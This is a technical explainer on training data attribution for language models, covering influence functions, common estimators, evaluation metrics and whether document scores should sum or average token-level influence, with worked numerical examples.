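# Combining token and chunk influence into document scores for language models

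## Background: tracing a model's answer to its training text

Training data attribution estimates how much individual pieces of training text contributed to a language model's output. A language model learns from a very large collection of documents, but training leaves only the model's parameters, often billions of numbers. Attribution methods start from an output and work back to the documents that influenced it. Researchers use them to debug wrong answers, to choose or filter training data, and to study what models memorize. Most users want a ranked list of documents, which requires one score per document. The calculation instead gives contributions at single tokens within fixed-length chunks of text, so a rule is needed for combining them.

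Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million passages of English web text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they searched C4 for the passages that made "Paris" a likely completion of the prompt "Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in the city of:". The passage their method ranked first does not mention Paris or anyone's birthplace. It is about another man, Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec, who turned the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* into 569 animated GIFs.

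This may or may not be a mistake, because a model that knows nothing about Forest can still guess a French city from a French first name. Chang and colleagues suspect this kind of guessing in other cases where the top passages match only part of a name. They also found top-ranked passages that were noise. For "Cadillac was formed in the city of: Detroit", the first result was a podcast announcement about gaming and comics. For better-known people, too many texts may be relevant. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that dozens of differently worded articles may state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, next to many statements about where other people were born. Finding the texts that state a fact is called fact tracing, and it can return different documents from a search for the texts that moved the model towards its answer.

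A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. If that token is "Paris" and its probability was 0.25, the loss is 1.39 (using natural logarithms), and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The loss of a whole text is the sum of these losses over its tokens, or in some implementations their mean. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps against the gradient. The query q is the output being explained, usually a prompt with a completion. Its loss L(q) counts only the tokens of the completion, so it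 equals minus the log-probability of the completion given the prompt.

### The influence formula

The obvious way to measure a document's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and check how the model's response to the query changes. Doing this leave-one-out retraining for every document in C4 would take 365 million training runs. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought into deep learning in 2017, estimate the result from the already trained model.

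The derivation is short. Give document d a small extra weight ε in the training objective. The best parameters θ now depend on ε, and the implicit function theorem gives their rate of change at ε = 0:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The log-probability of the query's completion is −L(q), so by the chain rule it changes at the rate −∇L(q)ᵀ dθ/dε. The two minus signs cancel, which leaves the influence score:

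score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The product ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d) is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(d) is the gradient of the document's loss, which describes how training on the document would push each parameter. H⁻¹ corrects for curvature. It shrinks the gradient along directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters in those directions would raise the loss on many other examples, and shrinks it less along directions that affect few examples. ∇L(q)ᵀ then measures how much the resulting parameter change affects the query's loss.

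An invented model with two parameters shows what the middle factor does. The first parameter controls the general format of biographical sentences, which thousands of documents share, and the second controls the link between one man and Paris. The query gradient is (2, 1). Document A, a biography of somebody else, has the gradient (5, 0), and document B, which states the birthplace, has (0, 3). Without the middle factor, A scores 2 × 5 = 10 and B scores 1 × 3 = 3. If the curvature is 100 along the first direction and 10 along the second, dividing by the curvature lowers A's score to 10/100 = 0.1 and B's to 3/10 = 0.3, so B ranks first.

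With the sign as written above, a positive score marks a helpful document, one whose presence in the training set makes the completion more likely. The highest-scoring texts for a query are called its proponents. Published formulas differ in sign. In their summary of earlier methods, Chang and colleagues add a minus sign because they express the predicted change in the query's loss, so a helpful document has a negative score. Yu and colleagues use the positive form and describe it as the estimated reduction in query loss.

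Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that a score of 1 means that adding one copy of the text to the training set raises the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by e, about 2.72. The probability of "Paris" would rise from 0.25 to 0.68, while a score of 0.1 would raise it only to 0.28. (This reading requires H to be the Hessian of the loss summed over the training set. If H is the Hessian of the average loss over N examples, the score has to be divided by N, which doesn't change the ranking.) The score is a linear extrapolation from a slope, so it is reliable mainly when it is small. For example, if the starting probability were 0.5, a score of 1 would predict an impossible probability of 1.36.

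Measured influence scores are mostly small. Grosse and colleagues scanned more than 5 million training sequences for their 52-billion-parameter model and found that values above 0.1 were rare. None of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence above 1. They concluded that the model had learned these completions from many examples together. The influence was still uneven. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences held between 12 and 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query. A document's rank therefore often depends on small differences between low scores, and how one adds them up can easily reverse the order.

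The derivation assumes that training ended at a single best setting of the parameters. This is usually false for neural networks, because many settings fit the data about equally well and training usually stops before reaching any of them. H may then have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal. The result describes a more local change, namely how the parameters would move if one trained on d while penalizing any drift from the current weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues expect this estimate to miss large reorganizations inside the model during training, and they leave open how well it tracks the effects people care about.

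### The main estimators

For a model with billions of parameters, H would have billions of rows and columns, making it too large to store or invert. Common estimators differ mainly in how they avoid this problem.

- The plain gradient dot product leaves H out and computes ∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(d).
- EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats the layers of the network as independent and builds each layer's share of the curvature from two much smaller matrices, which are cheap to invert.
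- TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, compresses every gradient by a random projection, applies a Gauss-Newton-style correction in the compressed space and averages over several trained models.
- TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, also compresses gradients, but first rescales them by the optimizer's record of typical gradient sizes; it then applies a curvature correction estimated partly from the queries and divides each gradient by its length (unit normalization).
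- SOURCE follows the training run in outline: Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, cut the run into a few segments and treat gradients and curvature as stationary within each.
- MAGIC follows the run exactly: Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate through every training step to obtain the true derivative of the query's loss with respect to each example's weight.

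The curvature correction is worth the extra computation. Grosse and colleagues tested how closely different estimators matched the answer to the local retraining question above on an 810-million-parameter language model, and EK-FAC came closer than the dot product. The dot product's top sequences had no noticeable relationship to the query.

Scores from different estimators do not share a scale. Unit normalization turns TrackStar's score into a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, so a TrackStar score of 0.3 does not measure a change in log-probability. MAGIC's score is still a derivative, and each entry measures how the query's value changes when the weight of one training example changes slightly. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this derivative the metagradient.

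The methods that follow the training run can also account for when a document appeared in training, which Bae and colleagues stress that a score from the final model alone cannot do. However, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson* that SOURCE and MAGIC need intermediate checkpoints (saved states of the model during training), so if developers release only a model's final weights, outsiders can apply these methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

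### Why a document score has to be assembled

The formula treats d as one object, but the loss of a text is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) writes the gradient of a layer's weights as a sum over token positions, where each term combines the layer's input at that position with the error signal passed back to it. The influence score of a 512-token training sequence is therefore the sum of up to 512 token scores. For the Forest query, the total doesn't show whether the passage about GIFs ranked first because of the tokens in "Jean-Baptiste" or because of many small contributions from the other tokens.

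Long documents add a second level of scores, because developers train on sequences of limited length and attribution methods compute one gradient per sequence. Grosse and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens, while the C4 passages of Chang and colleagues were up to 2,048 tokens long. A 5,000-token biography split into 512-token chunks gets ten separate scores, and the birthplace may appear only in the first chunk. Suppose that chunk scores 0.20 and the other nine score zero. The biography's score is 0.20 if the chunk scores are added and 0.02 if they are averaged. A one-chunk note with a score of 0.05 therefore ranks below the biography under adding and above it under averaging.

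### How researchers test a ranking

Some tests check whether the top-ranked texts state the fact, which requires labels for the correct documents. Others check whether the texts change the model, which requires more training. Five measures recur in the literature:

- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over queries of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first text that states the fact; a first hit in fourth place counts 0.25.
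- Recall@N is the share of a query's N known supporting documents that appear among its N highest-ranked ones.
- The tail-patch score is the rise in the completion's probability after one further training step on a retrieved text.
- Removal with retraining deletes the highest-ranked documents, trains again and records how far the model's performance on the query falls.
- The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the query outputs that an attribution method predicts and those of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

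Papers define recall differently. The definition of Recall@N above is from Yu and colleagues, whereas Chang and colleagues define Recall@10 as the share of queries with at least one supporting passage in the top ten. A method can score well on the second measure and still miss most of the relevant documents.

Park and colleagues predict the result for each subset in the LDS by adding up the scores of the examples it contains. They chose addition because nearly all attribution methods already assume it, including influence functions, whose first-order estimate of the effect of removing two documents is the sum of the estimates for each. The LDS requires many training runs. Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five models on each to average out the randomness of training, for a total of 500 runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data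 Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes the LDS as a standard metric for the field and shows how to reproduce the usual five-run version with two to five times fewer retrainings, though its largest language-modeling test used GPT-2, a small model by current standards. Chang and colleagues judged any such retraining infeasible for the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model, so they used the tail-patch score instead.

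Quirke and colleagues tested four of the estimators this way. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and retrained it 400 times. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. MAGIC scored high partly because it predicts the behavior of one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the training set can vary between runs. The other estimators usually aim to predict the average over many possible runs. Even so, the low figures for EK-FAC and TrackStar are a reason not to read much into small gaps between two documents' scores.

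Most comparisons also include BM25, a baseline that ignores the model. It is a classical search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In the variant that Grosse and colleagues wrote out, a word that occurs in 10 of a million documents adds about 11.5 to the score of any document containing it, and a word that occurs in half of them adds 0.7. The usual formula also gives higher scores to documents that repeat a query word and lower scores to long documents. BM25 would return the same ranking for a model that had never learned the fact being asked about. Even so, Chang and colleagues found it considerably better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact, though TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more.

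## Sum or mean: what each document score measures

In the biography example, summing the chunk scores ranked the two documents in the opposite order from averaging them. The same thing can happen with token scores, because a sum favors long documents and a mean favors short ones. If the score is meant to estimate the effect of deleting the document, the right rule depends on how much weight the training loss gave each token, which is usually specified in the training code.

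### Deleting a document, to first order

Suppose developers train a model by minimizing the average loss over all M tokens of the training set:

J(θ) = (1/M) × (sum of the loss ℓ over every token of every document)

Every token has the weight 1/M, whether it comes from a caption or a novel. Deleting a document with T tokens changes the weight of its T loss terms from 1/M to zero. By the influence formula, a small extra weight ε on one loss term changes the log-probability of the query's completion by ε × s, where s = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ is the score of that term and H is the Hessian of J. Deletion means ε = −1/M for each of the T terms, and to first order the T changes add up:

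change in log-probability ≈ −(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / M

The predicted effect of deleting the document is therefore the sum of its token scores over the total token count. Since M is the same for every document, ranking by the sum is the same as ranking by the predicted effect of removal. (After the deletion the loss is an average over M − T tokens, not M, but multiplying a whole loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum.)

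Some fine-tuning code averages the loss in two stages. It first takes the mean over each example's own tokens, then the mean over the N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) × (sum over examples of the example's mean token loss)

A token in a document of length T now has the weight 1/(N × T), so a token in a 50-token document counts 40 times as much as one in a 2,000-token document. The same steps as before give

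change in log-probability ≈ −(1/N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

and this time the effect is proportional to the mean. For the same token scores, the second formula gives the first one's result multiplied by the average document length and divided by this document's length. A document of average length comes out the same either way. One twenty times shorter than average matters twenty times more under example weighting.

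Both formulas multiply each token score by the weight that its loss term had during training, then add the results. The same rule covers cases that are neither a plain sum nor a plain mean. For example, fine-tuning code often ignores the loss on the user's prompt, so the prompt's loss terms have weight zero and T counts only the response tokens.

The derivation splits the document's gradient by loss term, while token scores split it by position. The two splits give individual tokens different values because the gradient at one position also reflects the losses at later positions. But both add up to the same total, so the result about sums and means holds either way.

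Like most attribution methods, the derivation assumes that effects add, in this case the effects of separate loss terms. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) lists going from individual scores to group scores among the field's persistent challenges, and a document is a group of tokens. There is some direct evidence that token scores predict the effect of removing tokens. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, most of them related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on a biosecurity test. They then trained again without the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 percent. This result supports the ordering of the tokens, but it doesn't show that the sum over a document predicts the size of the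 effect. MAGIC is also much more accurate than the estimators that are practical for pretraining.

### How training code weights tokens

In pretraining, a document's influence is nearly always the sum of its tokens' influences. Developers pack text into sequences of equal length, so taking the mean over each sequence and then over sequences still gives every token the same weight. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, define their training loss this way, with every sequence a window of 256 tokens. Because the loss is divided by this constant window length and not by the document's length, a document that fills eight windows has eight times the weight of a document that fills one.

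Fine-tuning is less uniform, because prompts and responses vary in length. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two ways of averaging the loss, using one sequence with 5 tokens and a total loss of 14 and another with 10 tokens and a total loss of 19. Averaging per sequence gives (2.8 + 1.9)/2 = 2.35, and averaging per token gives 33/15 = 2.2. The results are close, but per-sequence averaging gives each token a weight of 1/10 in the short sequence and 1/20 in the long one, while per-token averaging gives every token 1/15.

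Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) write in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that the standard fine-tuning loss averages over all response tokens in a batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update. This weighting falls between the sum and the mean. If the other seven documents in a batch of eight average 1,000 tokens, each token in a 50-token document has a weight of 1/7,050, and each token in a 2,000-token document has a weight of 1/9,000. The short document's tokens count about 1.3 times as much, compared with 40 times under example weighting, so the sum is a good approximation. The factor grows as batches get smaller and reaches 40 with one document per batch.

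That limit occurs in practice, since developers with little memory split each batch into smaller pieces and accumulate the gradients. *SPECTRUM* (2026), a paper on training a model on its own outputs, describes a schedule with one example per piece and states that every example then has the same outer weight, whatever its length. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that splitting a batch of two samples unintentionally switched the loss from weighting each token equally to weighting each example equally. The developers moved to a summed loss, which gives every token the same weight in every batch. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that the sum is the default in Open-Instruct, the fine-tuning code behind Tülu 3, although the mean is more common elsewhere.

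Limozin and colleagues found the same fault in three open-source training frameworks, OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl, which took the mean within each piece of a batch and then the mean of those means. Correcting it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score only from 48.3 to 49.1, or from 53.4 to 54.0 once they had also fixed a more serious bug. A developer could easily miss a difference that small. The fault matters more for attribution, because the weights of individual documents can change by as much as the ratio of their lengths.

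Even with a correct batch average, token weights vary somewhat between batches. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) studies language models trained on speech tokens, where grouping sequences differently in the first pass over the data lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.175. Most of that gain depended on the weights. When each token had a fixed weight instead of one over its batch's token count, the difference was +0.024, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An exact attribution score for such a model would require the batch records, and a plain sum is the reasonable substitute.

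### Why the papers disagree

Grosse and colleagues define the loss of a sequence as the sum over its tokens and call this choice important, though they acknowledge that the mean is common. Their reason concerns the curvature matrix H, not deletion. EK-FAC avoids computing second derivatives by sampling next tokens from the model's own predictions, computing the gradient for each sampled token, and averaging the outer products of these gradients with themselves. The result is the Fisher information matrix. The influence formula needs the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which equals the Fisher matrix only when the cross-entropy is a "matching loss" for the model's output layer.

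A loss meets this condition when it is the negative logarithm of a probability that the output layer supplies in a standard form, as the softmax layer of a language model does. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves the equality for a broad class of such distributions, the exponential family. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) suggests starting from a negative log density for the same reason. The summed loss of a sequence qualifies because adding −log p over the tokens gives −log of the probability of the whole sequence. The mean loss, which divides that sum by T, no longer equals −log of that probability.

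Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds of one of two possible next tokens, and that token has probability 0.25. The second derivative of the loss is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The expected squared gradient over sampled tokens is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², which is also 0.1875. For a sequence of four such predictions that share the parameter, both quantities are 0.75 with the summed loss. With the mean loss, the second derivative is 0.1875, but the expected squared gradient is 0.75/16, or about 0.047. The expected squared gradient therefore underestimates the curvature by a factor of four, the length of the sequence. For a 512-token sequence, the factor would be 512.

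If all sequences have the same length, as in the experiments of Grosse and colleagues, the error is constant and affects the ranking only through the small number they add to the diagonal of H. The error matters more when lengths vary, because the curvature from long texts shrinks most. This argument is about how to estimate H, and it doesn't establish that a document's score should be a sum. For a model trained with example weighting, one could compute the gradients from summed losses, give each example's curvature the weight 1/T it had in training, and still divide the final document score by T.

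*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) also uses sums, but without this argument. It obtains the influence of a full training document by adding the gradients of its tokens, and does the same for the generated text being explained. Using a sum instead of a mean for the generated text does not change the ranking, because that text is the same for every candidate document.

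Chang and colleagues also sum the gradients over all tokens of a training example, but TrackStar normalizes gradients to unit length. Dividing a gradient by T doesn't change its direction, so the sum and the mean give identical scores. Text length still affects the scores through the curvature correction, which mixes estimates from the training texts and the queries. C4 passages have larger gradients than single Wikipedia sentences because they are longer, and Chang and colleagues had to raise the queries' share of the mixture from 90 to 99 percent when they moved to C4.

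*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) defines an example's loss as the mean over its answer tokens and treats the gradient as the update the example would contribute during fine-tuning. That description fits example-weighted training. Under token weighting, the contribution would scale with the answer's length. The paper also describes LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, which compares gradients by cosine so that long answers don't dominate. As in TrackStar, the choice between sum and mean therefore doesn't affect LESS's scores.

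Yu and colleagues present the mean as the general practice, writing that gradient-based methods score a document "with the gradient of its mean token loss". This is accurate for many implementations, but not for the formulas of Grosse and colleagues or of TrackStar. The difference is hard to see in the notation because Yu and colleagues also write the document score as a sum of token scores. But the loss they differentiate already contains the factor 1/T, so each token score is divided by the document's length. A token score of 0.01 in a 200-token document on their scale corresponds to a score of 2 on the scale of Grosse and colleagues. Anyone comparing token scores across papers has to check how each paper defines the loss.

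### Four documents

An invented example shows how far the sum and the mean can diverge. The token scores are in arbitrary units and contain no factor of 1/T. Document A is a short note with five high-scoring tokens. Document B is long and slightly relevant throughout. Document C repeats one 20-token line 50 times, and one token in each copy scores 1. Document D has the same five high-scoring tokens as A inside a much longer text.

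| Document | Tokens | Token scores | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 tokens at 4, the rest 0 | 20 | 0.4 |
| B | 2,000 | every token at 0.02 | 40 | 0.02 |
| C | 1,000 | 50 tokens at 1, the rest 0 | 50 | 0.05 |
| D | 2,000 | 5 tokens at 4, the rest 0 | 20 | 0.01 |

The sum ranks C first, then B, with A and D tied. The mean ranks A first, then C, then B, and D last, although D contains everything that gave A its score.

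For removal, the training loss decides between the columns. Put the four documents in a training set of 10,000 documents and 10 million tokens, which makes the average length 1,000 tokens. Under token weighting, deleting A lowers the log-probability of the completion by 20/10,000,000, or 2 millionths, and deleting C lowers it by 5 millionths. Under example weighting, deleting A costs 0.4/10,000, or 40 millionths, while C still costs 5 because its length is exactly average. C should rank first for removal in the first case and A in the second. (The comparison holds the token scores fixed. Two models trained with different losses would have somewhat different parameters and curvature, so their token scores would differ as well.)

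When training weights tokens equally, the mean is still useful as a measure of influence per token. Suppose a developer wants to choose training text that helps with the query and has room for only a fixed number of tokens. B would use 2,000 tokens and contribute 40. Forty different notes like A would use the same number of tokens and, if their effects add, contribute 800. A developer who wants to suppress an answer by deleting at most ten thousand tokens should likewise start with the documents that have the highest means. If the limit is ten documents of any size, the developer should rank by the sum instead.

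Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the effect of leaving out a single example is very sensitive to the randomness of retraining. The gap between 40 for B and 50 for C in the removal ranking could therefore easily disappear in a real experiment. But the 40-fold gap between the means of A and D comes entirely from their lengths, which can be counted exactly.

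Payment to authors is harder, since people disagree about what the payment is for. Sindlinger and colleagues list credit and compensation for rights holders as a use of attribution, and Yu and colleagues warn that document scores may be too unreliable for this use. Suppose a company divides $100 among the four authors. A split in proportion to the sums gives A and D about $15 each, B $31 and C $38. A split in proportion to the means gives A $83, B $4, C $10 and D $2. If authors should be paid for the difference their documents made, the split should follow the removal effect, so for a model with token-weighted training it should follow the sum.

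The sum also has the advantage of not depending on where a document begins and ends. If D's author published it as forty separate pieces of 50 tokens each, and the token scores stayed the same, the pieces would still sum to 20. Under the mean, the piece with the five strong tokens would score 0.4, forty times the score of the whole of D. A payment scheme based on means would therefore reward authors for cutting their work into small pieces and leaving out the weak ones. But the sum rewards repetition. C would score 1 if it printed its line once, and it scores 50 because it prints the line fifty times. A company that doesn't want to pay for copies has to correct for repetition separately.

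Neither column accounts for redundancy between authors. If dozens of articles state the same fact, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, so a payment based on single removals would give every author close to nothing for a fact the model learned from all of them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging a document's contribution over all possible subsets of the training data. Quirke and colleagues note that the number of training runs needed to compute it exactly doubles with every added document.

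The sum and the mean both do poorly at finding the source of a fact in the example. If the five tokens scoring 4 are the ones that state the fact, A and D are equally good sources and should tie for first. The sum ranks both below a vaguely related text and a repeated line. The mean ranks A highly but puts D last. Scoring each document by its few highest token scores would tie A and D for first. A normalized score would also depend on the size of each document's gradient, which the table leaves out.

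The benchmark of Yu and colleagues has this problem in practice. Its documents that state a fact average about 240 tokens in the largest setting, while its distractors, single lines that copy the wording of the query but concern something else, have about 12. Dividing by length favors a distractor by about 20 to 1. A distractor with a total of 6 has a mean of 0.5, and a 240-token document needs a total of 120 to match it. Yu and colleagues trained on ten documents at a time with ordinary cross-entropy on every token. If their code averaged the loss over each batch, as fine-tuning code usually does, all tokens in a batch had the same weight, and the removal effect was closer to the sum than to the mean.

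Switching to the sum would not fix every problem in that benchmark. In the versions without distractors, the documents range only from about 200 to 295 tokens, so the sum and the mean rank them almost identically, and most of the gradient-based methods still did badly. Both the sum and the mean also include the scores of irrelevant tokens. As with the Forest query, a high score doesn't guarantee that a document states the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one with and one without the texts that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked which texts had the highest influence scores. The top texts were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

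## Computing a score for each token

A language model consists largely of linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. The model uses the same matrix at every position in a text, so each position adds a term to the matrix's gradient. A token score measures how much of the text's influence comes from the terms at one position.

### Splitting the gradient by position

Write the calculation in one linear layer as zₜ = W aₜ, where aₜ is the layer's input at position t and zₜ is its output there. Training code runs the text through the model and then works backwards from the loss, a procedure called backpropagation. This produces the output gradient gₜ, which lists how fast the loss of the whole sequence would rise if each number in zₜ increased slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient of the weights is

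∇L(d) = g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ

Each term is a matrix of the same shape as W. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th component of the output gradient times the j-th component of the input at that token position.

The influence formula combines this gradient with the query's gradient after the curvature correction. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so the corrected query gradient has a separate piece for each layer. Call that piece R and arrange it in the shape of W. The layer's share of the influence score is the sum of the products of matching entries in R and the weight gradient. Because the weight gradient is a sum over positions, the share is too, and its term for position t simplifies to gₜᵀ R aₜ. Adding these terms over the layers gives the token score:

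sₜ = sum over layers of gₜᵀ R aₜ

Here is an invented layer with two inputs and two outputs, processing a text of three tokens. The rows of R are (2, 0) and (1, −1).

| Position | Input aₜ | Output gradient gₜ | R aₜ | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, −0.3) | (0, −1) | 0.3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.2) | (2, 0) | −0.2 |

The token scores add up to 0.3, the same total as the ordinary calculation. That calculation first adds the three gradient terms, which gives a weight gradient with rows (0, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.1). Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of R and adding the products then gives 0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

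The total covers only the layers the method includes. Grosse and colleagues used the MLP layers, which process each position separately, and treated the attention layers, which pass information between positions, as fixed. In their token-level examples, Liu and colleagues included the linear layers in both the MLP and attention parts of the model. Two programs that include different layers can therefore give the same text different sequence scores, even before combining them.

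Without the curvature correction, R is the query's gradient, which is a sum over the query's positions. The token score is then also a sum over those positions. Each term is the dot product of the training and query inputs times the dot product of their output gradients. A training token scores highly when its input and output gradient both align with those at some query position, but a very large value of one dot product can also make up for a small value of the other. Liu and Yang (2024) similarly warn in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* that influence functions may overestimate the influence of tokens with large gradients.

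### What a token score does not measure

The score at a position is for the prediction of the next token. Grosse and colleagues illustrate this with a training passage that contains "President George Washington". If the passage is influential because the model learned to predict "George" there, the score appears on "President", the last word of the input for that prediction.

Liu and colleagues show the same offset in a paragraph about Michael Jordan's school days. The query was "Michael Jordan attended Emsley A. Laney High School in", and the answer was "Wilmington", which the tokenizer splits into several pieces. EK-FAC scored "Wil" highest and "in" second. The model predicts "Wil" at the position of "in" and the next piece of the name at the position of "Wil", so both scores belong to the prediction of the city. The plain dot product ranked "in" first and "Wil" second, but it also spread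 its scores over the whole paragraph, while EK-FAC gave almost no score to the text after the school's name. For a query about what the plain maskray, a stingray, eats, the dot product's highest-scoring positions included the last piece of "hunts", while EK-FAC concentrated on "of caridean", the words just before the answer, "shrimp". These are illustrations on a 410-million-parameter model, so they don't show how often the curvature correction helps.

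Token scores also mix in information from the rest of the sequence. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", attention brings information about "Curie" into the activations at "in". The error from predicting "Warsaw" also flows back through attention to the position of "Curie", so the score at "Curie" includes some credit for a word four tokens later. The last MLP layer is the only one where the output at a position affects just the next-token prediction made there.

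The highest-scoring token is not necessarily the one whose deletion would change the model most. Grosse and colleagues note that if a network's attention gathers information at punctuation marks, a comma could receive credit for a whole clause. They found token scores useful for locating the influential sentence or paragraph, but learned little from the sign of an individual token's score.

### Erasing a token instead

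Grosse and colleagues also define token influence more directly, as how the model would change if one erased a single token from a training sequence. In training, each token is both a target, which the model learns to predict from the preceding text, and an input, which the model reads when predicting later tokens. Grosse and colleagues erase these two roles separately.

To erase a target, we set the weight of its loss term to zero and leave everything else unchanged. The token's score is then the score of its own loss term, as in the earlier calculation for deleting a document, so these target scores also add up to the sequence score.

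Computing the target scores of all the tokens in a training text takes only two passes through the model. The first pass uses the original parameters. The second uses parameters moved a small step α in the direction H⁻¹∇log p(q), which makes the query's completion more likely. Each token's score is the rise in its log-probability divided by α. If α is 0.01 and a token's log-probability rises from −2.000 to −1.998, its score is 0.2. A token scores highly when a change that helps the model answer the query also helps it predict that token.

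Erasing an input is harder to define. A loss term with zero weight is absent, but the model needs an input at every position. Deleting a word moves all the later words and can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and replacing it measures the difference between two words. Grosse and colleagues set the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, to zero, and they acknowledge that they found no satisfying definition. Their code estimates the effect of rescaling the embedding slightly instead of removing it, which takes two backward passes per sequence. No real word has a zero embedding, and the effect of a slight rescaling may not predict the effect of setting the embedding to zero. Input scores also may not add up to the sequence score, so a document score can't be computed by summing them.

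The two kinds of erasure can still be informative together. For the query "Water is composed of", the most influential passage for the 52-billion-parameter model was about hydrogen cars and contained the same sentence. The word "water" had the highest input score, and "hydrogen" had the highest target score. This matches how a person would read the sentence as a source for the answer.

### Testing token scores by removal

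Quirke and colleagues tested target scores by retraining. Their library, Bergson, can give each training token's loss its own weight, and MAGIC then computes how the query's loss depends on each weight. Setting a weight to zero removes that token's loss without changing the order of the data or the makeup of the batches. Their biosecurity experiment used a starting model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its pretraining data. Removing the highest-scoring tokens raised the query's loss about 21 times as much as removing random tokens. The retrained model could still read the removed tokens as context, so the experiment provides little evidence about input scores, and it doesn't directly test position scores either.

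In version 2.4.0 of the library, from October 2026, Quirke and colleagues report a similar test on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For each query, they removed the loss terms of the top 1 percent of tokens and compared the result with random removal. With MAGIC's scores, removing these tokens raised the query's loss by 1.375, while removing the top 1 percent of whole sequences raised it by 0.100. The 1.375 rise is much larger than the 0.434 by which fine-tuning had lowered the average held-out loss. Ranking tokens with EK-FAC gave a rise of 0.863, and ranking them with BM25 gave 0.677.

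One likely reason is that removing selected targets biases the text that remains. If training skips the loss wherever "Warsaw" is the correct next word but keeps all the sentences about other cities, the model learns to avoid "Warsaw". That would also explain why BM25, which only matches words, does so much damage. The rise in loss after removing tokens therefore doesn't measure how much knowledge those tokens supplied.

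### Which methods allow the split

A training text's score splits exactly into token scores when it is linear in the text's gradient, meaning the score of a sum of gradients equals the sum of their scores. Some popular methods don't meet this condition, and others meet it but need a lot of computation to split the score.

| Method | Token scores | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, EK-FAC | Yes | The score is linear in the gradient |
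| TRAK, one projection per layer | Yes | The projection works on each position's two vectors |
| TRAK, one dense projection | Not in practice | Each token would need its own whole-model gradient |
| TrackStar, cosine similarity | Only as shares of the whole | The gradient's length depends on all tokens together |
| LESS with Adam's rescaling | No | The rescaling is not linear |
| MAGIC | Yes, for targets | Each loss term can have its own weight |

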